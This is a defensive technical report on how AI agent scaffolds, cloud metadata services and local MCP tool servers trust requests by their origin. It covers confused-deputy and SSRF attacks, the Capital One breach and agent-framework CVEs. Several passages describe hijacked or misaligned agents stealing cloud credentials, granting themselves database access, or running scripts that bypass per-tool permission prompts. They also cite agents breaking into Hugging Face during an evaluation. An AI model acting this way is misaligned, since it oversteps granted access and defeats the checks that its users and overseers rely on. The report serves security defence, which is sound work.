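# Implicit trust of internal endpoints in AI agent scaffolds and tool environments

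## Why systems trust requests from inside, and what an agent changes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It edits files, runs programs and fetches web pages from a particular machine, such as a developer's laptop or a virtual machine that a company rents from a cloud provider. Many other programs running there accept requests at an endpoint, which is an address where a program waits for calls. Some of these are internal endpoints, which only callers on the same machine or private network should be able to reach. The program behind an internal endpoint therefore often carries out any request it receives, without checking who sent it or what the sender is allowed to do. This is a form of implicit trust, which means accepting a request or a stored record because of where it came from.

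Systems have long trusted requests from inside the network because making every small program check its own callers takes work, and a firewall at the network's edge seemed to do the job once for all of them. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the result to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted to the level of that single check. The guide calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends keeping it as small as possible, because the checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it. On a company network, an attacker who gets through the perimeter can move from machine to machine unhindered.

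Implicit trust skips two checks that are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A system can do the first well and neglect the second. For example, a badge reader might recognise every employee but open the vault for all of them. Rose and colleagues want both checks to happen before a caller gets a session with any resource. Many internal endpoints perform neither and rely on the caller's position in the network instead.

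### One repair job, part by part

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a billing program that miscounts leap years. The model only reads and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its history. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Many engineers say "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. Scaffolds vary widely in size. The research baseline mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of Python and one shell tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, each with its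 own permission check.

Scaffolds trust some text because of its origin before the agent has done anything. Most look in the project folder for a file of standing instructions and add it to the model's input because of its location. Pi, a deliberately small agent in that study, does this even when the user has not marked the project as trusted. The developer's request, the instruction file, the source code and later the output of every command all reach the model as one stream of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell who wrote which words. Some scaffolds add labels. OpenHands, an open-source agent, wraps text from the repository in markers that call it untrusted, but these markers are also just text in the stream.

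The model now writes a tool call, perhaps a search for the date function, and the scaffold runs it. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of 13 open-source coding agents, found the same four kinds of tool wherever the model steers the work: tools to read, search, edit and execute. Execution matters most here because the agent has to run the program to test the repair, and on a laptop the command runs under the account of whoever started the agent. The operating system checks only that account, so a command that the model wrote can read whatever the developer can read. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that every stage of a locally installed agent, from the code that assembles the prompt to the code that opens network connections, has the user's full privileges, and no boundary inside the agent keeps a fault in one stage from affecting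 the others.

A sandbox, an environment meant to confine what the agent's code can reach, can supply a boundary from outside. It is often a container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel. Five of Rombaut's 13 agents rely on containers. Of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined in their July 2026 releases, five have no sandbox by default, and in Claude Code the user has to switch it on. A sandbox can also add an internal endpoint. In OpenHands, a small web server inside the container carries out actions sent by the scaffold outside, whereas other container-based agents run their commands in the container directly. Rombaut reasonably sees a clean boundary in this design, but it leaves open who else can reach the server and whether the server checks them.

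The repair needs a newer date library. A sandbox without direct internet access may get it from a package proxy, an internal service that downloads and caches software for other machines. If the work runs on a cloud virtual machine, a metadata service on the internal network gives that machine its settings and temporary credentials. A tool server may also offer the agent extra tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Any of these services may accept the agent's request only because it came from the right machine.

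When the job is done, the scaffold keeps a transcript, the stored record of messages, tool calls and results. OpenCode saves whole sessions in a database so that a user can resume them, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a background process that extracts memories from recent sessions and inserts them into new ones. Because the system wrote the record, the agent tends to treat it as true in later sessions. Xu and colleagues describe how poisoned text can remain unused in storage and then be loaded in a later session as trusted context.

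### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The agent could read the developer's private files and cloud keys because it ran under the developer's account, though nobody had given it permission to read them. Security engineers call this ambient authority, permission that comes with running in a place and applies to every request made from there. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, includes a small test in which the task needed four capabilities and ambient authority supplied all eight. The test's designers built the scenario themselves, so the ratio is weak evidence about real deployments. An agent on a laptop probably has far more than twice the permissions a leap-year fix requires.

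The standard example of how ambient authority goes wrong comes from the 1970s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in its own system directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", a permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

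It is hard to say which line of code was at fault, because Hardy finds a problem with each check the compiler might have made. It could have refused to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused SYSX by name, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could have refused to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code was correct until someone granted the licence.

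According to Hardy, the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and has no way to state whose authority it is using for each write. Tymshare first let programs switch between two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are single tokens that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file, so cannot pass one to the compiler.

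*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o, such as writing to the billing file. Then a confused deputy occurs when:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
- U sends a request to D;
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

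None of the four conditions requires a programming error, and an agent can meet them all in ordinary use. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. The system correctly identified the employee, but authorisation failed because the agent used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

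With agents, the second master can also be a stranger. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) updates Hardy's two masters to the person who installed the agent and whatever outside document or tool description the agent last retrieved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent delegates to a second agent for finance without passing on that the user had allowed only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and acts on it. The tool can authenticate its caller but has no way to detect that text in a stranger's email prompted the call.

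That paper lists what has changed since Hardy's compiler. A model now makes the decision, and its output is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives as content instead of as an explicit call. The last change seems the most troublesome, because the compiler received the file name in a parameter reserved for file names.

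### Server-side request forgery, and requests that need no forging

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a long-standing confused deputy problem in web security, in which a user gets a server to send a request, from its own position in the network, to a place the user could not reach. For example, a web application may offer to fetch a picture from any address the user supplies. If its server sits inside the company's network, the user can supply an internal address. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), an entry in a widely used list of web application risks, attributes the flaw to fetching a remote resource without validating the user-supplied address. Firewalls do not help much, because the request comes from a machine they already let through. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* notes that a server typically has broader access than an outside client.

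OWASP found SSRF relatively uncommon but easier to exploit and more harmful than the average flaw, and it attributes part of the rise in severity to cloud services. The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One is the usual example. According to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10*, a near-final draft of the 2025 list merged the separate SSRF entry into broken access control, the top category. That placement seems right, because the attack relies on both a missing address check and an internal service that doesn't require credentials.

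In the classic attack, the attacker is outside and needs a flaw to get a request sent from inside. Developers can close that route by repairing the picture-fetching feature. An agent with a shell or a fetch tool is already inside, and its job includes sending requests from there, such as when it installs a library or runs the billing program against a test database on the same machine. One of those requests can go to a sensitive internal endpoint even when every component is working correctly.

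Engineers do apply the older defence to agents. Zhang and colleagues count it as an SSRF fault when a scaffold fetches an address from the model without restriction, and the SSRF guards in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, always block cloud metadata endpoints. Such guards are useful, but they suit agents less well than web applications. OWASP advises developers to list permitted destinations and warns against listing forbidden ones. The permitted list is short for a feature that fetches pictures, but for a coding agent it depends on the next task and may well include internal services that the agent needs for some purposes and should leave alone for others. A check inside the fetch tool also doesn't cover programs that the agent starts from a shell, because they open their own connections.

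### Hijacked models and misaligned models

An agent may send an internal service a request that nobody in charge wanted, either because the model has been hijacked or because it is misaligned. A hijacked model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in content it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. A misaligned model acts against what its developers or users intend, with no attacker involved. NIST separates the two in its request for information, which lists attacks through adversarial data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives or satisfy the wording of a specification but not its purpose. NIST also refers more plainly to models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

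In the leap-year job, an attacker might hijack the agent by planting a passage in the date library's documentation that steers it towards the developer's credentials. A misaligned agent might instead see a test fail because it lacks access to a database, then use an internal service to grant itself that access without permission. The two cases look identical at the endpoint because the request comes from the same machine with the same permissions. A service that checks callers properly can refuse the request, whatever the model's reason for sending it.

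An attacker who hijacks a model chooses its goal, but has to get text in front of it to do so. Filtering or labelling untrusted content therefore helps somewhat, as does keeping it away from agents with strong permissions, but these defences will probably never be enough. Xu and colleagues report the view that prompt injection may be a structural weakness of current models, and that designers should build systems to withstand the injections that get through. With a misaligned model, there is no hostile text to filter out, because the goal comes from the model's training and task, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

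Strictly speaking, Hardy's story fits only the first case. The third condition in *Proof-of-Continuity* requires a request from somebody who lacks the privilege, and a misaligned model can misuse its access without one. Capabilities still limit the damage, because an agent cannot misuse what it has no access to, but they no longer establish whose authority an action rests on. The agent may use a valid capability for something its users never wanted. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that basic security principles remain relevant to agents and will need adapting. This problem may be part of what the respondents had in mind.

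*RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to NIST from researchers at Princeton, objects that the division leaves out inconsistent behaviour. It argues that agents need not be misaligned to pose a threat, because the same agent often produces different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. An agent might call the wrong internal service on one run in fifty without pursuing any goal. For defence, this belongs with misalignment, since there is again no hostile text to filter. It is presumably the milder problem, because a stray call usually ends at the first refusal, whereas a model pursuing a goal may try another route.

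## Cloud metadata services that hand out credentials

Suppose the billing program from the leap-year repair runs on a virtual machine that the company rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and it needs a credential to read invoices from cloud storage. A developer could write a password into the source code, but then anyone who saw the code would have the password, and it would keep working until somebody changed it. Metadata services solve this problem by giving programs temporary credentials on request.

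AWS's 2019 *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how the company's metadata service supplies credentials. An administrator creates a role, which is a named set of permissions such as reading stored invoices, and attaches it to a virtual machine. When a billing program on that machine needs the invoices, it sends a request to the metadata service at a fixed local address that only software on the machine can reach. The service returns temporary credentials for the role. The program presents these to the storage service, which checks what the role allows and releases the invoices. The credentials soon expire, and the program requests new ones.

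The storage service authenticates its caller and checks what that caller may do. In its original design, the metadata service did neither. Any program that could get a request to the local address received the credentials, because being on the machine was the only proof required. The role also belongs to the whole machine, so a picture converter running beside the billing program can collect the same credentials and read the same invoices, though it doesn't need them.

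### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the credit card applications of roughly 100 million people from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion on her sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), puts the number of Americans affected at 98 million. The breach also affected six million people in Canada.

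One of the bank's rented servers ran a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), Thompson searched for misconfigured firewalls that let outside commands run on the server, and used them to obtain credentials for the customers' roles. The news site Krebs on Security (2019) identified the method as server-side request forgery. The firewall passed a request to the metadata service, which answered because the request came from the bank's server. The storage service then accepted the credentials because they were genuine.

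The firewall played the same role as the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy problem. Its machine had permission to read the applications and used that permission on behalf of Thompson, who had none. Prosecutors included the trust placed in credentials in their fraud charge, arguing that each copying command implicitly represented its sender as a user with permission to give it. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and six computer offences in June 2022.

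Thompson scanned millions of public addresses, and the Ninth Circuit says she got credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30, including Capital One. Some of the credentials also let her create new virtual servers, which she used to mine cryptocurrency while the customers paid the bill. Capital One learned of the theft only in July 2019, from a security professional whom she had messaged about it in June. Copying data with valid credentials probably looks much like ordinary use, which may help explain the delay.

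The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 for moving major operations to the public cloud without first setting up effective risk assessment, and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). The OCC's announcement doesn't mention the breach, but AP (2022) links the fine to it and reports a tentative $190 million settlement with customers. Thompson was sentenced to time served, about 100 days, and five years of probation. According to CyberScoop, an appeals court threw out that sentence as unreasonably light, but the trial judge later reimposed time served and kept an order for $40.7 million in restitution.

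### What the second version changed

In November 2019, AWS released a second version of its metadata service, which takes advantage of how little control an attacker usually has over a forged request. Someone who abuses a picture-fetching feature can often choose the address the server visits, but not the kind of request it sends or what happens to the reply. Controlling the address was enough to exploit the first version, because it required only one ordinary request to the right address.

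The second version requires a program to open a session first, using a type of web request normally used to store data. The service returns a secret session token that lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine that opened the session. The program must include this token in every later request for settings or credentials. An attacker who can forge only simple fetch requests can't open a session, and one who can't read the service's first reply can't learn the token.

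AWS chose the unusual opening request after examining firewall products and finding that the vast majority of misconfigured ones don't pass it on. Reverse proxies, which relay outside requests to internal servers, normally add a label giving the original caller's address, so the metadata service also refuses to issue a token for any request with that label. AWS considered just requiring a fixed label on every request, but found many flaws that let attackers add their own labels. It says the two-step design also stops the vast majority of forged requests, but gives no counts for this or the firewall claim. The reasoning behind both seems sound.

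The hop limit protects against a different mistake, configuring the virtual machine to forward other computers' traffic. Every network packet carries a counter that each forwarding device reduces by one, and the device that reduces it to zero discards the packet. The counter typically starts at 64. In the reply that contains the session token, it starts at 1 by default, so the reply can reach a program on the virtual machine, but the machine discards it instead of forwarding it to another computer.

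The default limit of 1 may keep the token from an agent in a container with its own virtual network, because the container is one hop further away. It may also keep the token from containerised programs that legitimately need credentials, so administrators sometimes raise the limit for them. The agent's container may then be able to get the token too.

None of these measures stops code that already runs on the machine and can make its own requests. The billing program must be able to open a session and use the token, and an agent with a shell under the same conditions can do the same. The agent doesn't have to forge a request or break any rule that the metadata service enforces.

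Malware already targets credentials in the metadata service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of the monitoring company's customers, describes one such family of malicious software packages, called Shai-Hulud, which also looks for credentials elsewhere. These packages run on a machine because someone installed them. The study found software dependencies less than a day old in 21% of cloud applications, which leaves little time for anyone to spot a malicious release. A coding agent that installs the newest version of a date library takes the same risk. Datadog also reports that autonomous agents can now combine exposed metadata with overly broad credentials in intrusions lasting several days. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the intruding agents took a node's credentials from instance metadata.

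The session token works on only one machine, but by default a thief can use the role credentials it gives access to from anywhere until they expire, because cloud providers expose their control interfaces to the internet. Customers can add rules that accept a role's credentials only from expected networks or accounts. Datadog found some form of these rules at 55% of organisations in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, but mostly on individual storage areas. The rules help against a thief who uses the credentials elsewhere, but do much less against an agent that uses them on the machine where it found them.

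### How many machines still accept the old version

The second version protects a machine only if the first is turned off. Otherwise, an attacker with a forged request can use the first version instead. AWS initially left both on by default because customers had scripts that depended on the first. It also gave customers a way to count requests made with the first version, so they could turn that version off once the count reached zero.

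Customers have been slow to enforce the second version. Datadog Security Labs found that 93% of virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's machine-rental service, did not enforce it in September 2022. In the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 32% did. It also reported that the average organisation enforced it on 47% of its machines, so organisations with large fleets must have been further behind. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that one in two machines enforced it as of October 2025, and that older machines were less likely to.

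The November 2026 edition doesn't update this figure, so it is still the most recent. The true share has probably risen since, as customers retire old machines. But Datadog measures organisations that use its products, and companies that pay for monitoring may well configure their machines more carefully than others do.

Old machines are the hardest part to fix. AWS has been making IMDSv2 the default, but *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* warns that machines from before mid-2024 may still accept IMDSv1. An administrator can require IMDSv2 across an account, which prevents new machines set up for IMDSv1 from starting. But according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, this setting doesn't affect existing machines that already allow IMDSv1, so somebody has to find and change them. Google Cloud and Azure have less of this problem because they enforce comparable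 protection by default.

### Flaws in agent frameworks and AI servers

Several flaws in AI software have made Thompson's method possible again. The agent's involvement varies, and some of the flaws don't involve the model at all.

Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. In February 2026 its maintainers disclosed a security flaw, CVE-2026-25580. When a message to an agent links to a picture, recording or document, the framework downloads the file so that the model can read it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25580* explains that the download function did not check whether the link led to a public address. Some applications let the user's side supply the earlier messages of a conversation. An attacker could put a link to an internal address in that history, and the server would fetch it. The response could contain cloud credentials if the machine still accepted the first version of the metadata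 service.

The application and the internal service each trusted input because of its apparent origin. The application treated the message history as a true record of the conversation, though a stranger could have written it, and the internal service treated the download as a request from a legitimate program. The agent framework fetches the file before the model reads it, so nothing the model decided could have prevented the request.

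Wiz, a cloud security company, lists the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10 and reports no confirmed exploitation at the time of disclosure. Applications that take links only from their own developers were never at risk. Version 1.56.0 fixed the flaw by making the framework check where a link leads before fetching it. The fix blocked private addresses by default and metadata addresses in every configuration.

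The block on metadata addresses was incomplete. The same network address can be written in several forms, and the blocklist missed some IPv6 forms. This second flaw, CVE-2026-46678, affected versions 1.56.0 to 1.98.0, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.99.0. Attackers could exploit it only under much narrower conditions than the first. According to Rapid7, another security company, a developer had to turn off the default protection against private addresses for a link that an outsider could influence. The framework's standard connections to chat interfaces never turned this protection off. The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.9.

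The second flaw probably exposed few applications, but it supports OWASP's advice against lists of forbidden destinations. The maintainers had written code specifically to block access to one known service, and they still missed some ways of writing its address.

In 2026, attackers moved faster against two other AI programs, exploiting a flaw in each within hours of disclosure. The flaws were CVE-2026-33626 in LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, and CVE-2026-64849 in MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments. Attackers can send requests to these AI servers directly, so we can't learn much from either case about how agents behave. But both cases show that operators can't count on having time to install a patch. During those hours, a machine is much better protected if it already refuses old-style metadata requests or has no role worth stealing.

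### The MCP survey

Agents play a larger part in the flaws of MCP servers, the programs that offer them tools. A tool may fetch whatever web address the model gives it. If a hijacked model passes it an internal address, the tool server sends the request from its own position in the network, so the attacker never has to contact the server. *Otto Support*, a review of three such cases by the security firm Bishop Fox, calls the flaw an old web vulnerability in new packaging and warns that one mishandled address can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

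A widely repeated figure suggests the problem is very common. Security Horror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that BlueRock Security scanned over 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers in early 2026 and found 36.7% of them, or more than 2,500, potentially vulnerable to server-side request forgery. The post doesn't explain how BlueRock identified potentially vulnerable servers, and it drops the word "potentially" a few sentences later.

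Many of the flagged servers may not be vulnerable. A scanner can easily flag any tool that accepts a web address, including tools that check the address properly or run where there is nothing internal to reach. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined over 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI system had identified were exploitable. Their method may have little in common with BlueRock's, so the two percentages shouldn't be multiplied, but their result is a good reason not to assume that a flagged server is vulnerable.

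A separate study from TrendAI, the research group where Oliveira and Fiser work, found 4,982 security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 MCP servers, or about 23%. These issues included forged requests, unauthorised file access and command injection. The 36.7% figure for forged requests alone looks high by comparison, although the two samples may differ a lot. It seems that the flaw is common in MCP servers and that nobody has published a reliable rate. The study also found that servers with verification badges had nearly as many issues on average as those without, so a badge is little help in choosing a safe server.

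The best evidence in the BlueRock work is a single demonstration on the MCP server for MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts files into plain text for language models. The server accepted web addresses without checking where they led. The researchers directed it to the metadata service of the AWS machine it was running on, and it returned the credentials for that machine's role. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* adds that the machine must be using the first version of the metadata service. The machine must also have a role attached, or there are no credentials to take. Many MCP servers run on developers' laptops, which have no cloud metadata service.

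When these conditions hold, the result is arguably worse than in an ordinary web application. A tool returns the credentials as output, so they enter the model's input and probably the stored transcript. The agent may then be able to use them with its other tools, without further help from the attacker.

### The endpoint or the role behind it

After the Capital One breach, AWS and its critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. In October 2019, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon. They argued that Google had included protection against forged requests since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, while Amazon kept selling a defective service, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. A researcher had publicly demonstrated the problem in 2014. *Wyden and Warren to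 FTC*, a release from Wyden's office, also cited an email that the senators considered proof that Amazon already knew about the problem.

Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had written to Wyden that August that request forgery "was not the primary factor". He blamed the bank's misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". A spokesperson later added that the attacker had already gained so much access that she could have used other methods.

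Amazon was right about the permissions. Krebs on Security reported that the firewall's role could list and read the files in any of the bank's storage areas, which a firewall has no obvious need to do. The court's figures also suggest that the permissions attached to each role made a large difference. Thompson took credentials from at least 200 entities but data from at least 30, and the opinion says she downloaded data where the credentials permitted it. It doesn't explain what happened at the rest. She may have lost interest in some, but narrow roles presumably protected others.

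Amazon's argument that the endpoint mattered little is weaker. Three months after Schmidt's letter, the company released a metadata service designed to protect against misconfigured firewalls in the vast majority of cases. If Capital One's server had required that version in March 2019, the attack as it happened would probably have failed. The method used was still harmful, even if the spokesperson is right that another would have worked. Wiz names both the forged request and the excessive permissions as root causes, which seems the fairest account. Fixing either would probably have prevented most of the loss.

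A better endpoint can tell forged requests from real ones, but an agent on the machine sends real requests, so the role matters more with agents. This problem remains on Google's Vertex AI, a platform on which customers build and run agents, even though Google has dealt with simple forgery. In January 2026 the security firm XM Cyber reported that Vertex AI users with limited permissions could obtain the credentials of a more powerful identity that Google manages on the customer's behalf. Google replied that the behaviour was "working as intended". In March Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an agent deployed on the platform could expose the credentials of a Google-managed identity whose default permissions were broader than the agent needed.

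Google's answer is defensible insofar as the metadata service worked as designed. Code ran in a place with an attached identity and received that identity's credentials. But a customer who gives an employee limited permissions expects them to stay limited. If running code on the platform gives the employee stronger permissions, then permission to run code there grants far more access than it appears to, and the customer needs to know that before granting it. The Vertex AI cases are the closest to this report's main concern because the credentials belong to the environment in which an agent normally works.

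Narrowing a role is difficult. Tafani-Dereeper recommends tools that compare a workload's permissions with the ones it actually uses, so that administrators can remove the rest. This suits a billing program that does the same thing every night, but a coding agent's needs change with each task, so its past use is a poor guide to what it will need. Tafani-Dereeper also warns that permissions can be stronger than they look, citing a ready-made AWS policy for its software marketplace that can lead to full administrator access. Some organisations make the more basic mistake of running virtual machines in the account that manages all their other accounts. Datadog found that 14% did so, up from 9% in 2025, and one compromised machine in that account can put the whole organisation at risk.

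Even a well-chosen role doesn't solve Hardy's problem. If the agent must read test invoices to check its leap-year repair, it can use the same credentials to read them for any other reason, and the storage service can't distinguish the two uses. Where possible, it is better to give the agent's machine no role. A file converter like MarkItDown needs none, and neither does a coding agent that only edits files and runs tests locally. AWS also lets customers turn off the metadata service entirely, so that neither a forged request nor the agent's own can get anything from it.

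## Local tool servers that trust whoever can reach them

A developer's laptop has no metadata service to turn off, but it does have other internal endpoints, and many of them now belong to tool servers. These servers often listen on loopback, also called localhost, the network address a machine uses to connect to itself. Each listening program uses a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the machine. Traffic to a loopback address never leaves the machine, so someone elsewhere on the network can't connect directly.

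Listening only on the loopback address keeps other computers from connecting to a server, but it doesn't separate the users of one machine. On a shared machine, a program running under any account can normally connect to a port that another account opened. Even on a laptop with one user, the web browser regularly runs code written by strangers. Developers have nonetheless long treated loopback as a form of access control. They assume that only the laptop's own programs can connect and that the owner chose those programs, so every request is the owner's and a password is unnecessary.

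### How a web page reaches a local program

Modern web pages include code that the browser runs on the visitor's machine. If that code sends a request to the loopback address, the request comes from the visitor's machine, so a local server that checks only where the connection came from will accept it.

The best-known precedent is a small web server that Zoom's video-calling program installed on Macs, which the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh disclosed in July 2019. Zoom had added the server to spare people a click that Apple's Safari browser required before opening a call. The server accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page could put a visitor into a call, with the camera on unless the user had changed a setting. It also stayed on the machine when people uninstalled Zoom, and could reinstall the program. Zoom at first defended the design but dropped it within days,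 and Apple sent out an update that removed the server from Macs.

An attacker who abused Zoom's server only had to send a request. Browsers let a page send some kinds of request to other sites, but the same-origin policy normally stops the page from reading the replies. This makes it harder for a malicious page to carry out a two-way exchange with a tool server, such as asking which tools it has and then using one.

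DNS rebinding gets around the rule. DNS turns a site's name into a numerical address, and the name's owner chooses the address. In a rebinding attack, the attacker points the name at their own server while the page loads, then switches it to the visitor's loopback address. The browser identifies a site by its name, which hasn't changed, so it treats the local program as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read the program's replies.

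A local server can detect this with a simple check. A web request carries a Host header, which names the site the browser is contacting, and often an Origin header, which names the site whose page sent the request. The browser sets both, and the page can't change them. After a rebinding, the Host header still contains the attacker's name, so a server that accepts only requests addressed to localhost will reject the request.

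### A pipe or a port

MCP gives a scaffold two ways to communicate with a tool server. In the simpler one, called "stdio", the scaffold starts the server itself and exchanges messages with it through a pipe, a private channel that the operating system sets up. The pipe has no network address, so a web page cannot connect to it.

Alternatively, the tool server can listen on a port and use HTTP. This helps teams because several agents can share one server, and it can keep running between sessions or move to another machine. But browsers also use HTTP, so if the server runs on a developer's laptop, the developer's browser can reach it too. The server then needs a way to distinguish the browser's requests from those of an agent.

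### Protection that developers had to switch on

Developers often build tool servers with an official kit, a library of code for one programming language, so a kit's default settings end up in many servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that the TypeScript kit included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. If a developer ran a server over HTTP on localhost without authentication and left the protection off, a malicious website could use the server's tools and read its data on behalf of a user who visited the site. Servers that communicate over a pipe were not affected. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

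The kits for other languages had much the same problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* describes it in the Python kit, with the same score. The security company Mondoo lists it for the Go kit as CVE-2026-34742, fixed in version 1.4.0. GitLab's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* adds that a page could reach servers on the visitor's own machine and elsewhere on their private network. Playwright MCP, a Microsoft server that lets agents control a web browser, did not check the Origin label before version 0.0.40, according to GitLab's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server vulnerable to DNS Rebinding Attack*. So many separate projects most likely made the same omission because their developers all assumed loopback was private.

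The new defaults cover only some servers. From version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit, a server checks the Host label automatically if the developer created it with the kit's standard function and it listens on localhost. Developers who built their own web server around the kit have to add the check themselves. Tool servers running on an older version of a kit don't get the new defaults until someone updates them. GitLab also notes that MCP's security guidance advises against running HTTP servers locally without authentication. The new defaults make that setup safer, but they still don't check who is calling.

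MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing tool servers, had a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-49596, with a severity score of 9.4. The Inspector consists of a web interface for the developer and a local proxy that connects the interface to tool servers by pipe or by port, according to Oligo Security, which disclosed the flaw. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE records that before version 0.14.1 the proxy didn't authenticate the interface, so it would launch commands for anyone who could reach it. *PT-2025-25442*, an entry from Positive Technologies, says that an attacker could run any code on a developer's machine just by luring the developer to a malicious website that combined a known browser flaw with a forged request.

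Oligo's Avi Lumelsky wrote in the firm's report that the flaw exposed "a new class of browser-based attacks against AI developer tools" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The tools were new, but the attack is close to what Leitschuh found in Zoom six years earlier. The consequences were far worse because the Inspector's proxy could start programs, while Zoom's server could open calls.

Zealynx's *CVE-2025-49596* attributes the flaw to a "local-network trust assumption" and reports that Anthropic fixed it by adding authentication. Authentication is a stronger fix than a Host check because an outside page lacks the required credential, whichever browser trick it uses. Running tool servers over pipes wasn't enough protection in this case. A tool server on a pipe has no address of its own, but the proxy had one and would start such servers on request.

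### When the caller is already on the machine

Host and Origin checks work because the browser sets these headers and the page can't change them. But a program started by an agent with a shell can connect to any loopback port on the laptop and set the headers to any value. It doesn't need to fake them, because its request to localhost really is local. The Java advisory says that rebinding lets an attacker call tools "as if they were a locally running MCP connected AI agent", which an agent on the laptop can already do.

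This also weakens scaffolds' permission prompts. Claude Code, for example, checks permission tool by tool. Suppose a mail tool listens on a port and the user has asked to approve every message. A script the agent runs from its shell could contact the tool directly, and the scaffold would register only that the agent had run a script. The user may well have approved the script, thinking it was a test.

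A pipe blocks that route to the running server, but the agent might start a second copy if it can read the settings file that holds the server's credentials. A secret token has a similar weakness on an ordinary laptop, because it usually sits in a file that the developer's account can read, and the agent runs under that account. Authentication on loopback therefore reliably keeps out web pages, but it restrains a local agent only if something else, such as a container or a separate user account, stops the agent from reading the secret.

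Containers help because each one normally has its own loopback address, so an agent inside can't reach the laptop's local servers unless somebody opens a route. Loopback trust can still cause problems around a container, as it did when a shared package service answered a request to its own loopback interface. Docker's control interface raises a related problem.

Even if only the scaffold can reach the tool server, a hijacked model can still misuse the tools it is supposed to have. Pluto Security makes this point about the official MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The server holds an access token that can start builds, trigger rollbacks and read logs. A language model fills in every field of every tool call, using text such as source files, bug reports and build logs, any of which an outsider may have written. Authenticating the agent wouldn't prevent this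 misuse, just as it didn't protect the payment tool that acted on a stranger's email.

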